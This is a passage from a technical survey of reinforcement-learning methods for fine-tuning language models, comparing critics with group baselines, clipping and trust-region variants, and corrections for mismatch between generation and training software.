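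A weighted average of the group baseline and the critic can have a lower error than either one alone. Suppose the group baseline has a mean squared error of 0.08, the critic has one of 0.04, and their errors are uncorrelated. The best weight on the critic is then 2/3, which gives the average a mean squared error of about 0.027.

TETHER did better than the ordinary critic on all four tasks. It beat the group mean on Reasoning Gym and on MiniF2F, a set of formal proofs with feedback from a proof checker, matched it on CodeIO, and did worse on Sudoku. Oddly, the weight on the critic rose highest on Sudoku, where using the critic alone had worked worst. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the critic eventually became accurate, but that its early errors had already set the policy back. If so, pretraining the critic for longer might have prevented much of the damage, as value pretraining did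 in VC-PPO and VAPO.

### The critic as the reward

Li and colleagues used a critic in place of the answer checker. Their method, reward-free policy optimization (RFPO), takes a critic from 800 steps of ordinary PPO and freezes it. An answer earns a reward of 1 if the critic's final prediction, after a correction for length, is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The same critic provides the baseline. This rule agreed with the checker on 93.4 percent of the 512 answers used to set the threshold.

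After 300 steps of training, RFPO averaged 41.1 percent on four test sets, compared with 41.8 percent for PPO with the checker. Both started from a policy that scored 40.0 percent, so they gained only 1.1 and 1.8 points, each measured from one checkpoint. These results show that the frozen critic did no great harm, but not that the two methods are equal. RFPO is also "reward-free" only in this last stage, because its critic had already learned from about 560,000 checked answers.

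A critic has a practical benefit because it can score an unfinished answer. When Li and colleagues stopped answers at 4,096 tokens, about half were incomplete. At that limit, RFPO averaged 47.6 percent on validation problems and used 264 GPU-hours, while PPO averaged 46.6 percent and used 327. PPO with a limit of 5,120 tokens scored highest, at 48.3 percent, but used 388 GPU-hours. RFPO failed at 1,024 tokens, where less than 1 percent of answers were complete. Training scores rose, but validation accuracy fell from 49.1 to 39.1 percent.

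The length correction and the threshold were both necessary. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic gave longer ones lower scores. This error would only have added noise in a baseline, but when the critic's raw score was the reward, the policy shortened its answers by 73 percent within 100 steps. With the correction but no threshold, accuracy on the AIME 2026 contest peaked at 29.2 percent, above the 25.0 percent for PPO with the checker, and then declined.

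### Token-level values without a critic

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, tried to get token-level credit from the policy itself. Their starting point is a property of the best possible policy $\pi^*$ under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. For every token before the last,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}-\beta\,\text{KL}_t=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where $\text{KL}_t$ is the average log-ratio at that position. The left side needs only the policy and the reference model, and the right side is the change in value that VinePPO estimates by sampling. Over a whole answer, the left sides should add up to the final reward minus the prompt's value. VIMPO trains the policy to bring this sum close to the reward minus the group mean. It also uses each token's left side as its advantage in a PPO-style update.

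The equation holds for the optimal policy but not for one that is still learning. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every left side is zero. The gradient of VIMPO's first loss is then exactly the REINFORCE gradient with a group-mean baseline, scaled by $\beta$. Later, the token advantages measure how far the policy has already moved toward or away from each token, so they reinforce those changes whether or not the token helped.

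VIMPO nevertheless did better than GRPO on mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter model, averaging 39.5 percent on four benchmarks compared with GRPO's 37.4. When Kang and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training rewards at random, VIMPO averaged 35.9 percent after 200 steps and GRPO 32.2. They ran each version only once, tuned the two settings specific to VIMPO, and did not compare it with PPO, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether VIMPO can replace a critic.

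### A critic late in training

One argument for critics is that they should become more useful as the policy improves. A weak model fails in many ways, but a strong one may fail because of a few bad decisions in a long solution, and a group mean penalizes the whole solution for them. For this reason, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (*Limite 1B*, 2026) trained Violetto, a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model, with group means in the first two reinforcement learning runs and a critic in the third.

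The critic first trained for 501 updates while the policy stayed fixed. The policy then improved on all seven benchmarks in only 59 updates. Its score rose from 91.35 to 94.01 percent on AIME 2026 and from 43.42 to 50.80 percent on the much harder Apex Shortlist. The gains on the other five were between 1.0 and 2.9 points. The second run, which used group means, had made almost no progress in 179 updates.

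Prignano and colleagues attribute the gain to both the critic and a stronger starting checkpoint, which they had fine-tuned on new solutions between the two runs. They also doubled the maximum answer length for the third run. On AIME 2026, the average answer grew from about 21,000 to 30,000 tokens, which could account for some of the gain. Without a group-mean run from the same checkpoint with the same length limit, the critic's share of the gain is unknown.

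### Robots, and agents that work over many turns

Critics matter much more in classical control, the setting they came from, than in language model fine-tuning. *Learning Without Critics?* (De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with GRPO and several other methods that had no critic, using ten random seeds for each. The tasks ranged from balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) to controlling the simulated Humanoid. PPO was clearly better on every task except CartPole, where it often reached the maximum score and then got worse. On HalfCheetah, none of the methods without a critic learned anything until the discount was lowered from 1.

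This comparison involves more than credit assignment. GRPO gave every action in an episode the same advantage, based on the total return. For a running robot, that return includes rewards from before the action. A language model that gets one reward at the end has no such earlier rewards. GRPO's groups also mixed unrelated episodes, while the responses in a language model's group share a prompt.

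The methods without a critic also had to wait for complete episodes. HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so eight parallel copies use 8,000 steps per round, and the budget of a million steps allows 125 rounds. PPO's critic let it end each round after 128 steps per copy, so it got nearly 1,000 rounds from the same budget. The study supports using a critic, bootstrapping and discounting together for robots, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of a baseline that changes within an episode.

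Long agent tasks share some of these conditions. Tool results add randomness that a prompt-level baseline can't remove, and both groups and VinePPO's continuations are resource-intensive because they require copying the environment. A partial transcript may also reveal a lot about the outcome, as a robot's tilt shows that it is about to fall. For example, if half of a program's tests already pass, a critic can use that to predict whether the task will succeed.

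Hou and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained agents with one episode per prompt, and replacing the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for the same prompt gave decent results, but far worse ones than the critic did. On four mathematics benchmarks with a Python tool, their full method averaged 83.6 percent, compared with 79.6 percent for GRPO with the same clipping. Some of that lead may come from fresher data, since GRPO has to wait for the slowest answer in each group.

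Their critic also needed careful training. They pretrained it on a large dataset and updated it twice for every policy update, as Prignano and colleagues later did, and froze its attention layers, which had been the main source of instability. A version that seems to lack these refinements averaged 80.9 percent, only 1.3 points above GRPO, and standard VAPO collapsed during training.

An ordinary critic may not be worthwhile even on a long task with many turns. The Sudoku task had many turns and up to 32,768 tokens, yet the group mean beat the ordinary critic. The rules and starting grid were fixed, so there was no randomness in the task for a critic to account for, and it was hard to tell from a half-filled grid whether it could still be solved. A critic is more promising for software agents whose tests report progress along the way, especially when running each task eight times would take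 more compute than training a critic.

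## Clipping and the trust region

PPO clips the probability ratio to keep the policy near the one that generated the data. In a language model, the ratio for one sampled token can be a poor measure of how far the distribution over a 100,000-token vocabulary has moved.

### When clipping does nothing

As long as a token's ratio is inside the limits, the gradient of its term in PPO's objective is

$$\nabla_\theta\big(\rho_t\hat A_t\big)=\rho_t\,\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

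Before the first update on a batch, the policy being trained is the one that generated the responses, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping does nothing. The gradient is the plain policy gradient. A trainer that takes a single step per batch is therefore running REINFORCE with a baseline, and changing $\epsilon$ has no effect. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise state in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the unclipped objective matches the true change in expected reward in both value and gradient when the two policies are equal.

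The probability ratios start at 1 only if the software that generates responses and the software that computes gradients give each token the same probability. These probabilities often differ slightly even when the weights are identical, because of rounding and other implementation details.

With several steps per batch, the later steps also use ratios other than 1, but most ratios stay close to 1 at the usual learning rates. Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, took four steps per batch and found a mean ratio of 1.0002. Only 0.215 percent of tokens had ratios above 1.2, but the largest ratio was about 40.

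### Four combinations of advantage and ratio

What PPO does with a token whose ratio has moved depends on the sign of the advantage. With $\epsilon=0.2$, there are four cases:

| Advantage | Probability since sampling | PPO's rule | Largest possible ratio in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Has risen | Gradient is zero above a ratio of 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Positive | Has fallen | No limit | 1 |
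| Negative | Has fallen | Gradient is zero below a ratio of 0.8 | 1 |
| Negative | Has risen | No limit | Unbounded |

PPO drops updates that would push a ratio further from 1 and keeps those that would bring it back. The last row shows a case that clipping doesn't limit, and it can make gradients explode because a penalized token with a ratio of 5 gets five times its normal weight in the update.

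An older variant, dual-clip PPO, closes the gap by ignoring penalized tokens above a high ratio, usually 3. Liu and Chen go further with ABC-GRPO, which clips the ratio at 0.8 and 1.2 whatever the sign of the advantage. A clipped ratio is a constant, so its gradient is zero and the token with a ratio of 5 drops out of the update. So does a penalized token with a ratio of 1.3, although its update would have moved the policy back toward the old one. Liu and Chen describe the effect on the first token as a reduction from 5 to 1.2, which is the change in the objective's value.

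On three sets of contest problems, Qwen3-4B-Base trained with GRPO averaged 34.5 percent on single attempts and solved 59.4 percent of the problems at least once in 64 attempts. Adding a limit only in the fourth case raised these figures to 37.7 and 67.2 percent, and ABC-GRPO reached 38.3 and 70.3 percent. Dual-clip PPO, which also ignores tokens with enormous ratios, scored 34.5 and 61.7 percent. Most of the gain must therefore come from penalized tokens with ratios between 1.2 and 3, rather than from the few tokens with enormous ratios that Liu and Chen blame for GRPO's weaker results.

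Their sensitivity test supports this reading. Raising the limit in the fourth case from 1.2 to 1.3 cut the policy's entropy from 0.39 to 0.045, nearly as low as GRPO's 0.036. This result is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that having a limit matters more than its value. They trained each method with one random seed, and ABC-GRPO's lead over DAPO on single attempts (38.3 versus 36.5 percent) was not statistically significant.

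### Rare tokens and common tokens

The original idea of a trust region was to limit the change in the whole distribution. One measure of that change is the total variation (TV) divergence, which is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others:

$$D_{\text{TV}}=\frac12\sum_a\big|\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\big|=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big|\rho(a)-1\big|$$

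PPO checks $|\rho-1|$ only for the sampled token, which Qi and colleagues call a noisy single-sample estimate of the divergence. In their example, a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100. PPO stops reinforcing it long before that point, although its probability has risen by less than 0.01. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, which is still above the lower limit of 0.8, but it has lost 0.19, about 19 times as much as the first token gained.

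Measuring the change by KL divergence gives a similar result. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) approximates a token's contribution to the divergence as $\tfrac12\,p\,(\rho-1)^2$, where $p$ is the token's initial probability and $\rho$ is the probability ratio. At a ratio of 1.2, a token that started at 0.8 contributes 0.016, and one that started at 0.01 contributes 0.0002. PPO treats the two changes as equal, though the first contributes 80 times as much.

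Qi and colleagues tested whether this slows learning by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics without clipping tokens that had a probability below 0.1. The reward rose considerably faster, and removing both clipping limits for these tokens worked better than removing only one. Removing only the upper limit kept the entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but then the entropy collapsed and the reward fell.

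They also listed the tokens that GRPO clipped most often. The lists contain numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which they take as evidence that clipping interferes with reasoning. This is weaker evidence than the training runs, because the lists rank tokens by raw counts and so would favor common tokens regardless of how clipping behaved. The lists also contain "the", "a" and the comma.

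### A bound for long answers

The classical guarantee behind trust regions contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is infinite when there is no discount. Qi and colleagues derive a version for answers of at most $T$ tokens with a single reward at the end. It starts from a surrogate that counts each token's change separately:

$$L(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[R(y)\sum_t(\rho_t-1)\Big]$$

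The surrogate goes wrong because changes at different positions multiply. If an answer has 100 tokens, each with a ratio of 1.01, the surrogate counts a 100 percent rise in the answer's probability. The true rise is $1.01^{100}-1$, or 170 percent. Bounding this error gives two guarantees on the improvement in expected reward:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{old}})\ \ge\ L(\pi)-2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,\big(D_{\text{TV}}^{\max}\big)^2$$

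$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{old}})\ \ge\ L(\pi)-4\,\xi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t D_{\text{TV}}(s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\xi$ is the largest possible size of the reward, and $D_{\text{TV}}^{\max}$ is the largest divergence at any position in any answer. Both guarantees depend on how much the distribution changes, not on the sampled token's probability ratio.

These guarantees are far too loose to use for setting a limit. With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of 1,000 tokens and a maximum divergence of 0.01, the first guarantee subtracts about 200, although the expected reward cannot change by more than 1. Reducing the subtracted term to 0.1 would require a maximum divergence of about 0.0002 under the first guarantee, or an average divergence of 0.000025 per token under the second.

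Divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), the method that Qi and colleagues propose, uses limits hundreds of times larger than these. It multiplies each token's term $\rho_t\hat A_t$ by

$$M_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \hat A_t>0,\ \rho_t>1 \text{ and } D_t>\delta\\ 0 & \text{if } \hat A_t<0,\ \rho_t<1 \text{ and } D_t>\delta\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Like PPO, this mask drops only updates that lead away from the old policy, but $D_t$ measures divergence rather than the probability ratio. Storing the full distribution at every position would take too much memory, so the simplest version groups all tokens except the sampled one into a single category. Its TV divergence is $|\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)-\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)|$. With $\delta=0.15$, DPPO keeps reinforcing the token that rose to 0.01 and stops penalizing the one that fell to 0.80. A version that tracks the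 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

### Training without a trust region

Qi and colleagues tested whether a trust region is redundant at the small learning rates used for language models, around $10^{-6}$. They used the same setup that *Best Practice Critic Optimization* used to test its critic repairs, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model (a distilled DeepSeek-R1) on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. Each round used eight answers to each of 64 problems and took four gradient steps. They used a 16-bit number format that makes differences between the two pieces of software easier to see.

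Without any mask, the gap between the probabilities computed by the training software and the generation software kept growing until performance collapsed. DPPO kept the gap small and reached almost perfect scores. But both DPPO and a method with ordinary clipping collapsed when they measured ratios against probabilities recomputed by the training software, instead of the original ones from when the model generated the answers. Using the original probabilities also avoids the recomputation, which Qi and colleagues put at about 25 percent of the training computation.

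Qi and colleagues then looked for the smallest mask that would prevent the collapse. It was enough to block updates on penalized tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5, for example from 0.9 to 0.4. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. The updates that caused the collapse made up at most 0.5 percent of the total. Qi and colleagues suspect that heavily penalizing a token with high probability under the model damages the model's existing knowledge.

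The experiment is presented as part of a case against ratio clipping, but PPO's mask would have blocked the same updates. A token whose probability has fallen by at least 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5, well below PPO's lower limit of 0.8. The experiment is good evidence that long training needs a trust region, and that the region must be centered on the policy that actually generated the data. The evidence against ratio clipping comes from the slower learning on rare tokens.

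Ahmadian and colleagues trained language models without ratio clipping, but they took only two small steps per batch, which kept the policy close to the old one anyway. Their runs therefore support the claim that language models do not need clipping, but not the much riskier claim that they do not need a trust region.

### A higher upper limit, and a cap on the weight

The best-known fix is DAPO's Clip-Higher, which raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. It is meant to let unlikely tokens gain probability faster, so that the policy keeps exploring. Cai and colleagues object that this does almost nothing for rare tokens. A token that starts at a probability of 0.01 can now rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012, while one that starts at 0.8 can rise to 1 instead of 0.96.

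The first part of the objection is too strong, because the limits reset with each batch. A token whose probability rose by the full amount every time would need 22 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5 with the old limit and 16 with the new one. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Clip-Higher raised GRPO's average on three mathematics contests by 2.1 to 2.9 points for three models and lowered it by 0.7 points for a fourth.

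MiniMax's CISPO keeps every token in the update and caps only its weight. It replaces $\rho_t$ in the gradient with $\min(\rho_t,C)$, which it treats as a constant. With $C=3$, a token with a ratio of 100 still gets three times the normal weight, whereas PPO would give it none if the advantage were positive. This preserves the learning signal from rare tokens and bounds the update in the fourth case in the table. But the cap limits only each token's contribution, and many contributions can still add up to a large change in the policy. In Qi and colleagues' test, CISPO collapsed even earlier than the version with no cap. It also collapsed in one of their runs with a 30-billion-parameter model.

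### Limits that depend on the token's probability

Li and colleagues keep PPO's form of clipping but compute the limits from a chosen divergence. If TV divergence is capped at $\delta$, a token with probability $p$ can have a ratio between $1-\delta/p$ and $1+\delta/p$, so its probability can change by at most $\delta$. This is the same rule as DPPO's. The two methods also lead to the same formula with KL divergence, and both papers use $\delta=0.05$. Cai and colleagues derive limits of $1\pm\sqrt{\delta/p}$, which widen more slowly as $p$ falls.

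The rules differ in how far a token's probability can move before its gradient becomes zero:

| Rule | Rising from 0.01 | Rising from 0.8 | Falling from 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, $\epsilon=0.2$ | 0.012 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.0128 | No limit | 0.79 |
| Cai and colleagues, $\delta=0.02$ | 0.024 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| BandPO or DPPO with KL, $\delta=0.05$ | 0.078 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| DPPO with TV, $\delta=0.15$ | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
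| DPPO with TV, $\delta=0.2$ | 0.21 | No limit | 0.79 |

BandPO beat GRPO by 2.4 to 4.4 points on single attempts on all four models, which had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. It beat Clip-Higher by 0.8 to 3.1 points. Li and colleagues ran each experiment three times. Early in GRPO's training of a 3-billion-parameter model, up to 60 percent of the clipped tokens had a probability below 0.2 and had reached the upper limit. BandPO clipped about as many tokens in total but almost none of this kind, and its entropy ended about ten times higher.

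Another of their experiments helps separate the two halves of the argument against ratio clipping. They loosened BandPO's limits on common tokens to match Clip-Higher but kept the wide limits on rare ones. This version scored between 0.2 points lower and 2.2 points higher than Clip-Higher, so wider limits for rare tokens helped some models and not others. Restoring the tight limits on common tokens added 0.2 to 1.5 points. Both changes seem to help a little.

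Qi and colleagues report bigger advantages for DPPO. They compared it with CISPO and with GRPO using Clip-Higher in five setups, on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. DPPO learned faster in all five and reached higher final scores. GRPO became unstable or collapsed in some of them.

The TV version used $\delta=0.2$ in four of these setups. The last row of the table shows that this setting treats common tokens almost exactly as Clip-Higher does, and would let the token in the paper's own example fall from 0.99 to 0.80. The TV version's advantage must therefore come almost entirely from looser limits on rare tokens. It is less clear why looser limits also made training more stable. Differences between the two pieces of software may mostly affect the ratios of rare tokens, which would make ratio clipping drop many of them unnecessarily.

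Faster learning does not always produce better answers when the reward comes from a learned model. Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on chat tasks, and after 450 steps DPPO had a reward of 70.3, compared with 45.2 for GRPO. They also used AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference. The length-corrected win rate rose from 59.4 percent before training to 80.9 percent with DPPO and 77.1 percent with GRPO at step 150, but later checkpoints did worse.

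### Limits on something other than the token's distribution

*Towards Better Training Signal* (Huang, Liu and Chen, September 2026) argued that a trainer should limit the product of the ratio and the advantage, because the size of an update depends on that product. Its method, ACPO, drops a token when $\rho_t\hat A_t$ is outside the range from $-\alpha$ to $\alpha$, with $\alpha$ set to 2 or 3. At $\alpha=2$, a token with an advantage of 0.5 stays in the update up to a ratio of 4, and one with an advantage of 1.6 stays in only up to a ratio of 1.25.

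Lee, Lyou and colleagues (2026), in *QUATRO*, return to a constraint on the KL divergence, applied to the distribution over whole responses to each prompt. If half the answers to a prompt are right, a limit of 0.01 lets the success rate rise to about 57 percent in one round, and a limit of 0.1 lets it rise to about 72 percent. The best policy within the limit multiplies the probability of response $y$ by $e^{A(y)}$, where $A(y)$ is a rescaled reward that depends on the limit. QUATRO steers toward this policy by weighting the gradient of each response's log-probability by

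$$\rho(y)\,\big(A(y)-\log\rho(y)\big)$$

If $A(y)=0.5$, the push weakens as the response's probability grows, reaches zero at 1.65 times its old value, and reverses beyond that. Clipping only stops the push and does not bring the policy back.

*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) also replaces the hard cutoff with a gradual penalty. Its method, R²VPO, penalizes the batch average of $(\rho-1)^2$, because half of that average approximates the KL divergence when the policies are close. The penalty is meant to spare rare but valuable tokens, but squaring $\rho-1$ makes it severe for these tokens. The token whose probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 would add about 9,800 to the sum being averaged.

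All of these methods restrain the update in some way, but not all of them stop the kind of change that caused the collapse in Qi and colleagues' test, a penalized token that keeps losing probability:

| Method | What it limits | Past the limit | Penalized token that keeps falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Clip-Higher | Each token's ratio, in two of the four cases | No further push away | Stops at a ratio of 0.8 |
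| ABC-GRPO | Each token's ratio, in all four cases | No push in either direction | Stops at a ratio of 0.8 |
| CISPO | The weight of each token's gradient | Push continues at the capped weight | Does not stop |
| DPPO, BandPO | The change in each token's distribution | No further push away | Stops when the change reaches $\delta$ |
| ACPO | Each token's ratio times its advantage | No push in either direction | Normally does not stop |
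| QUATRO | The KL divergence over whole responses | Push reverses | Reverses for the whole response |
| R²VPO | The variance of the ratio over a batch | Penalty grows | Reverses if the penalty is strong enough |

ACPO lacks this protection because the product of ratio and advantage shrinks toward zero, away from the limit, as the token's probability falls. It still outperformed ordinary clipping on four Qwen models, by 1.6 to 4.0 points with PPO and by 0.6 to 1.5 with GRPO. However, Huang and colleagues compared the best checkpoint of each run, chosen by its score on the test problems, so a later collapse would not show in the results. The Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also trained for only about 200 steps with PPO. Without longer runs, it is hard to know whether ACPO is safe or would collapse with more training.

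Lowering QUATRO's trust-region limit makes answers more varied but single attempts less accurate. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a limit of 0.1 gave 32.6 percent on single attempts and 63.7 percent with 256 attempts per problem, while a limit of 0.001 gave 29.7 and 68.7 percent. GRPO scored 31.7 and 64.4 percent, so the smaller limit did two points worse than GRPO on single attempts and about four points better with 256.

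Lee and colleagues also made up to five passes over each batch and, in separate runs, raised the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$. GSPO, which clips the probability ratio of each whole response, became unstable under both changes, but QUATRO did not. When they removed the $\log\rho$ term from QUATRO and made two passes over each batch, the KL divergence spiked and the reward collapsed.

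## Training on data from an older or different policy

The case for plain REINFORCE assumes that the current policy wrote every response in the batch. This assumption fails in three ways:

- A trainer may take several gradient steps on each batch, so every step after the first uses slightly old data.
- It may generate responses and update the model at the same time on separate machines, which leaves the generating copy with old weights.
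- The generation software and the training software may disagree about a token's probability, even with the same weights.

PPO's clipping was designed for making several updates on the same batch. Asynchronous training adds another source of old data, because the trainer keeps updating the model instead of leaving processors idle until the longest responses finish. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, by Marek and Ryabinin (2026), notes that some coding episodes take minutes and others take days. One batch, or even one response, can therefore contain text from several versions of the model. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides the delay into the updates made while a response is being written and those made while the finished response waits to be used for training.

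### Why two programs disagree about the same model

Computers round after every operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. Marek and Ryabinin point out that in one 4-bit number format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 gives 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) gives 2. Generation software produces one token at a time, while training software processes a whole response at once, so the two often add the same numbers in different orders.

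*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) attributes the mismatch to BF16, the 16-bit format in which most models are trained. BF16 can represent very large and very small numbers, but it is imprecise, and the next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078. The older FP16 format has a narrower range but is eight times as precise, so its next number after 1 is 1.00098.

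To measure the effect, they had a 1.5-billion-parameter model answer contest problems, then recomputed the probabilities with training software. The mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller with FP16 than with BF16, and with BF16 it grew with the length of the response. At the start of their BF16 training runs, the largest gap in a single token's probability was about 0.9 in one training framework and 1.0 in another.

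Many systems generate responses in 8-bit formats to save time, which widens the gap. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured a difference per token of about 0.02 in log-probability, or 2 percent in probability, with an 8-bit generator, and below 0.001 in log-probability with a 16-bit one. Over long responses, the 8-bit differences added up to 8.9, which changes the probability of the response by a factor of about 7,300.

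### Correcting for the difference

Importance sampling reweights data from one policy to estimate an average under another. Let $\mu$ be the policy that generated the responses and $\pi$ the policy in training. If $\mu$ can produce every response that $\pi$ can, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,R\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big]=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,R\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla J$$

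The correction is exact on average, but the weight is the product of the ratios for every token. If every ratio is 1.001, a 10,000-token response gets a weight of $1.001^{10000}$, or about 22,000.

Real ratios lie on both sides of 1, but their product still varies widely. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted responses that would give an equally precise estimate. If the log-ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the effective sample size for responses of $T$ tokens is a fraction $e^{-Ts^2}$ of the batch size. With $s=0.02$ and 10,000 tokens, that fraction is 1.8 percent, so a batch of 512 responses has an effective sample size of about nine.

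Splitting the product shows what a cheaper correction leaves out. For the token at position $t$,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=\Big(\prod_{k<t}\rho_k\Big)\;\rho_t\;\Big(\prod_{k>t}\rho_k\Big)$$

The first product corrects for how often $\pi$ would reach this point in the text, and the last corrects for how $\pi$ would finish the response. Token-level importance sampling drops both and keeps $\rho_t$:

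$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R\sum_t\rho_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

A token-level weight does not grow with the length of the answer, but using it gives the gradient of the surrogate objective from the trust-region bounds, in which the old policy generates everything before and after the token. If the old policy started 1 in 100 answers with a certain method and the current policy starts half of its answers that way, token-level weights give the later steps of that method a fiftieth of the influence they should have.

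Han and Hu also point out that an update can satisfy the surrogate's guarantee and still make the current policy worse. The surrogate guarantees that a small enough update makes the policy better than $\mu$, but $\mu$ may already be worse than the current policy, for instance because of coarse rounding.

Truncated importance sampling limits the noise by replacing any ratio above a cap $C$ with $C$, while masked importance sampling drops the term. Both work at either level, and both introduce some bias. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, 2026) uses a cap that tightens as the model's confidence in the token rises. This method had the best average score over five mathematics benchmarks on each of three models.

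GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) also computes one ratio for the whole response, but takes its geometric mean, as *HISPO* (2026) sets out:

$$s(y)=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\Big)^{1/T}$$

For the 10,000-token response with ratios of 1.001, and a cap of 3 where there is one, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Weight on each token's gradient | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | Nothing |
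| Token-level, with or without a cap | 1.001 | The choice of each token |
| GSPO, before dividing by length | 1.001 | Very little |
| Response-level, truncated | 3 | The whole response, up to the cap |
| Response-level, masked | 0 | The whole response, if the ratio is below the cap |
| Response-level | 22,000 | The whole response |

According to *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026), the exponent $1/T$ is meant to curb the exponential growth of the raw ratio. It does so by removing nearly all of the correction. GSPO seems to work mainly as a filter that drops whole responses that have drifted too far. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this on a 30-billion-parameter model by removing GSPO's weights and keeping its clipping. The learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped. The filter needs tight limits because PPO's usual limit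 of 1.2, applied to the geometric mean, would let a 100-token response become 83 million times as likely.

### Removing the mismatch at its source

Qi and colleagues compared these corrections with simply switching to FP16, using the same 1,460 solvable mathematics problems as the critic and trust-region experiments. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73 percent training accuracy in one framework and 84 percent in the other, then collapsed. Token-level truncation delayed the collapse and raised the peaks to 82 and 88 percent. GSPO lasted even longer, although it did not use the generation software's probabilities.

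Only masking at the response level prevented collapse, and it learned slowly because its importance weights were noisy. It reached 95 percent on the training problems and 34 percent on AIME 2024. With FP16, the basic response-level estimator reached about 99 and 39 percent without any truncation, and the other algorithms performed almost identically.

Every run took four gradient steps per batch, so the FP16 runs also trained on slightly old data, with no visible harm. In this test, rounding was a much bigger problem than reusing each batch. This supports using simple methods, provided the generation and training programs produce matching results. Generating in 32-bit precision while training in BF16 also prevented collapse, but generation took nearly three times as long.

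FP16 has drawbacks too. Its largest number is about 66,000, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that overflow could be a problem in extremely large models. Small gradients round to zero unless the trainer scales up the loss first. Generation in FP16 is also slower than in 8-bit formats.

Mixture-of-experts models have an additional source of mismatch. In each layer, a router sends every token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. A rounding difference that would barely matter elsewhere can send a token to a different expert. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) addresses this with rollout routing replay, which records the experts used during generation and reuses them in training. The router can still learn because gradients flow through the weights it gives to those experts. The paper reports much smaller mismatch and more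 stable training.

Replayed routes become outdated as the router changes. In *PR²*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore train a small predictor of the router's future choices and use the predicted experts in both generation and training. With GRPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, this scored 40.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 28.0 percent for an ordinary form of routing replay and 30.9 percent for GSPO. Consistent routes alone therefore didn't give the best result, because the trainer also had to update the experts that the model would use next.

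### Why adding a constant to the reward can matter

When tokens are sampled from the current policy $\pi$, subtracting a baseline from the reward does not change the expected gradient, because the score (the gradient of a token's log-probability under $\pi$) averages to zero. If the tokens come from a different policy $\mu$, this average is generally not zero, so the baseline can change the expected gradient. Importance weights correct this, but truncating them partly undoes the correction.

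Suppose the generator picks token A with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2, while the trainer gives each 0.5. The exact weights are 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B, and a cap of 2 reduces the second to 2. The table shows the average push on A's logit when every token earns 1, when only B earns 1, and when the trainer adds 1 to both rewards of the second case:

| Method | Both earn 1 | A earns 0, B earns 1 | A earns 1, B earns 2 |
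|---|---|---|---|
| Exact importance weights | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| No correction | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Weights capped at 2 | 0.05 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Score centering | 0 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Capped weights with score centering | 0 | −0.21 | −0.21 |

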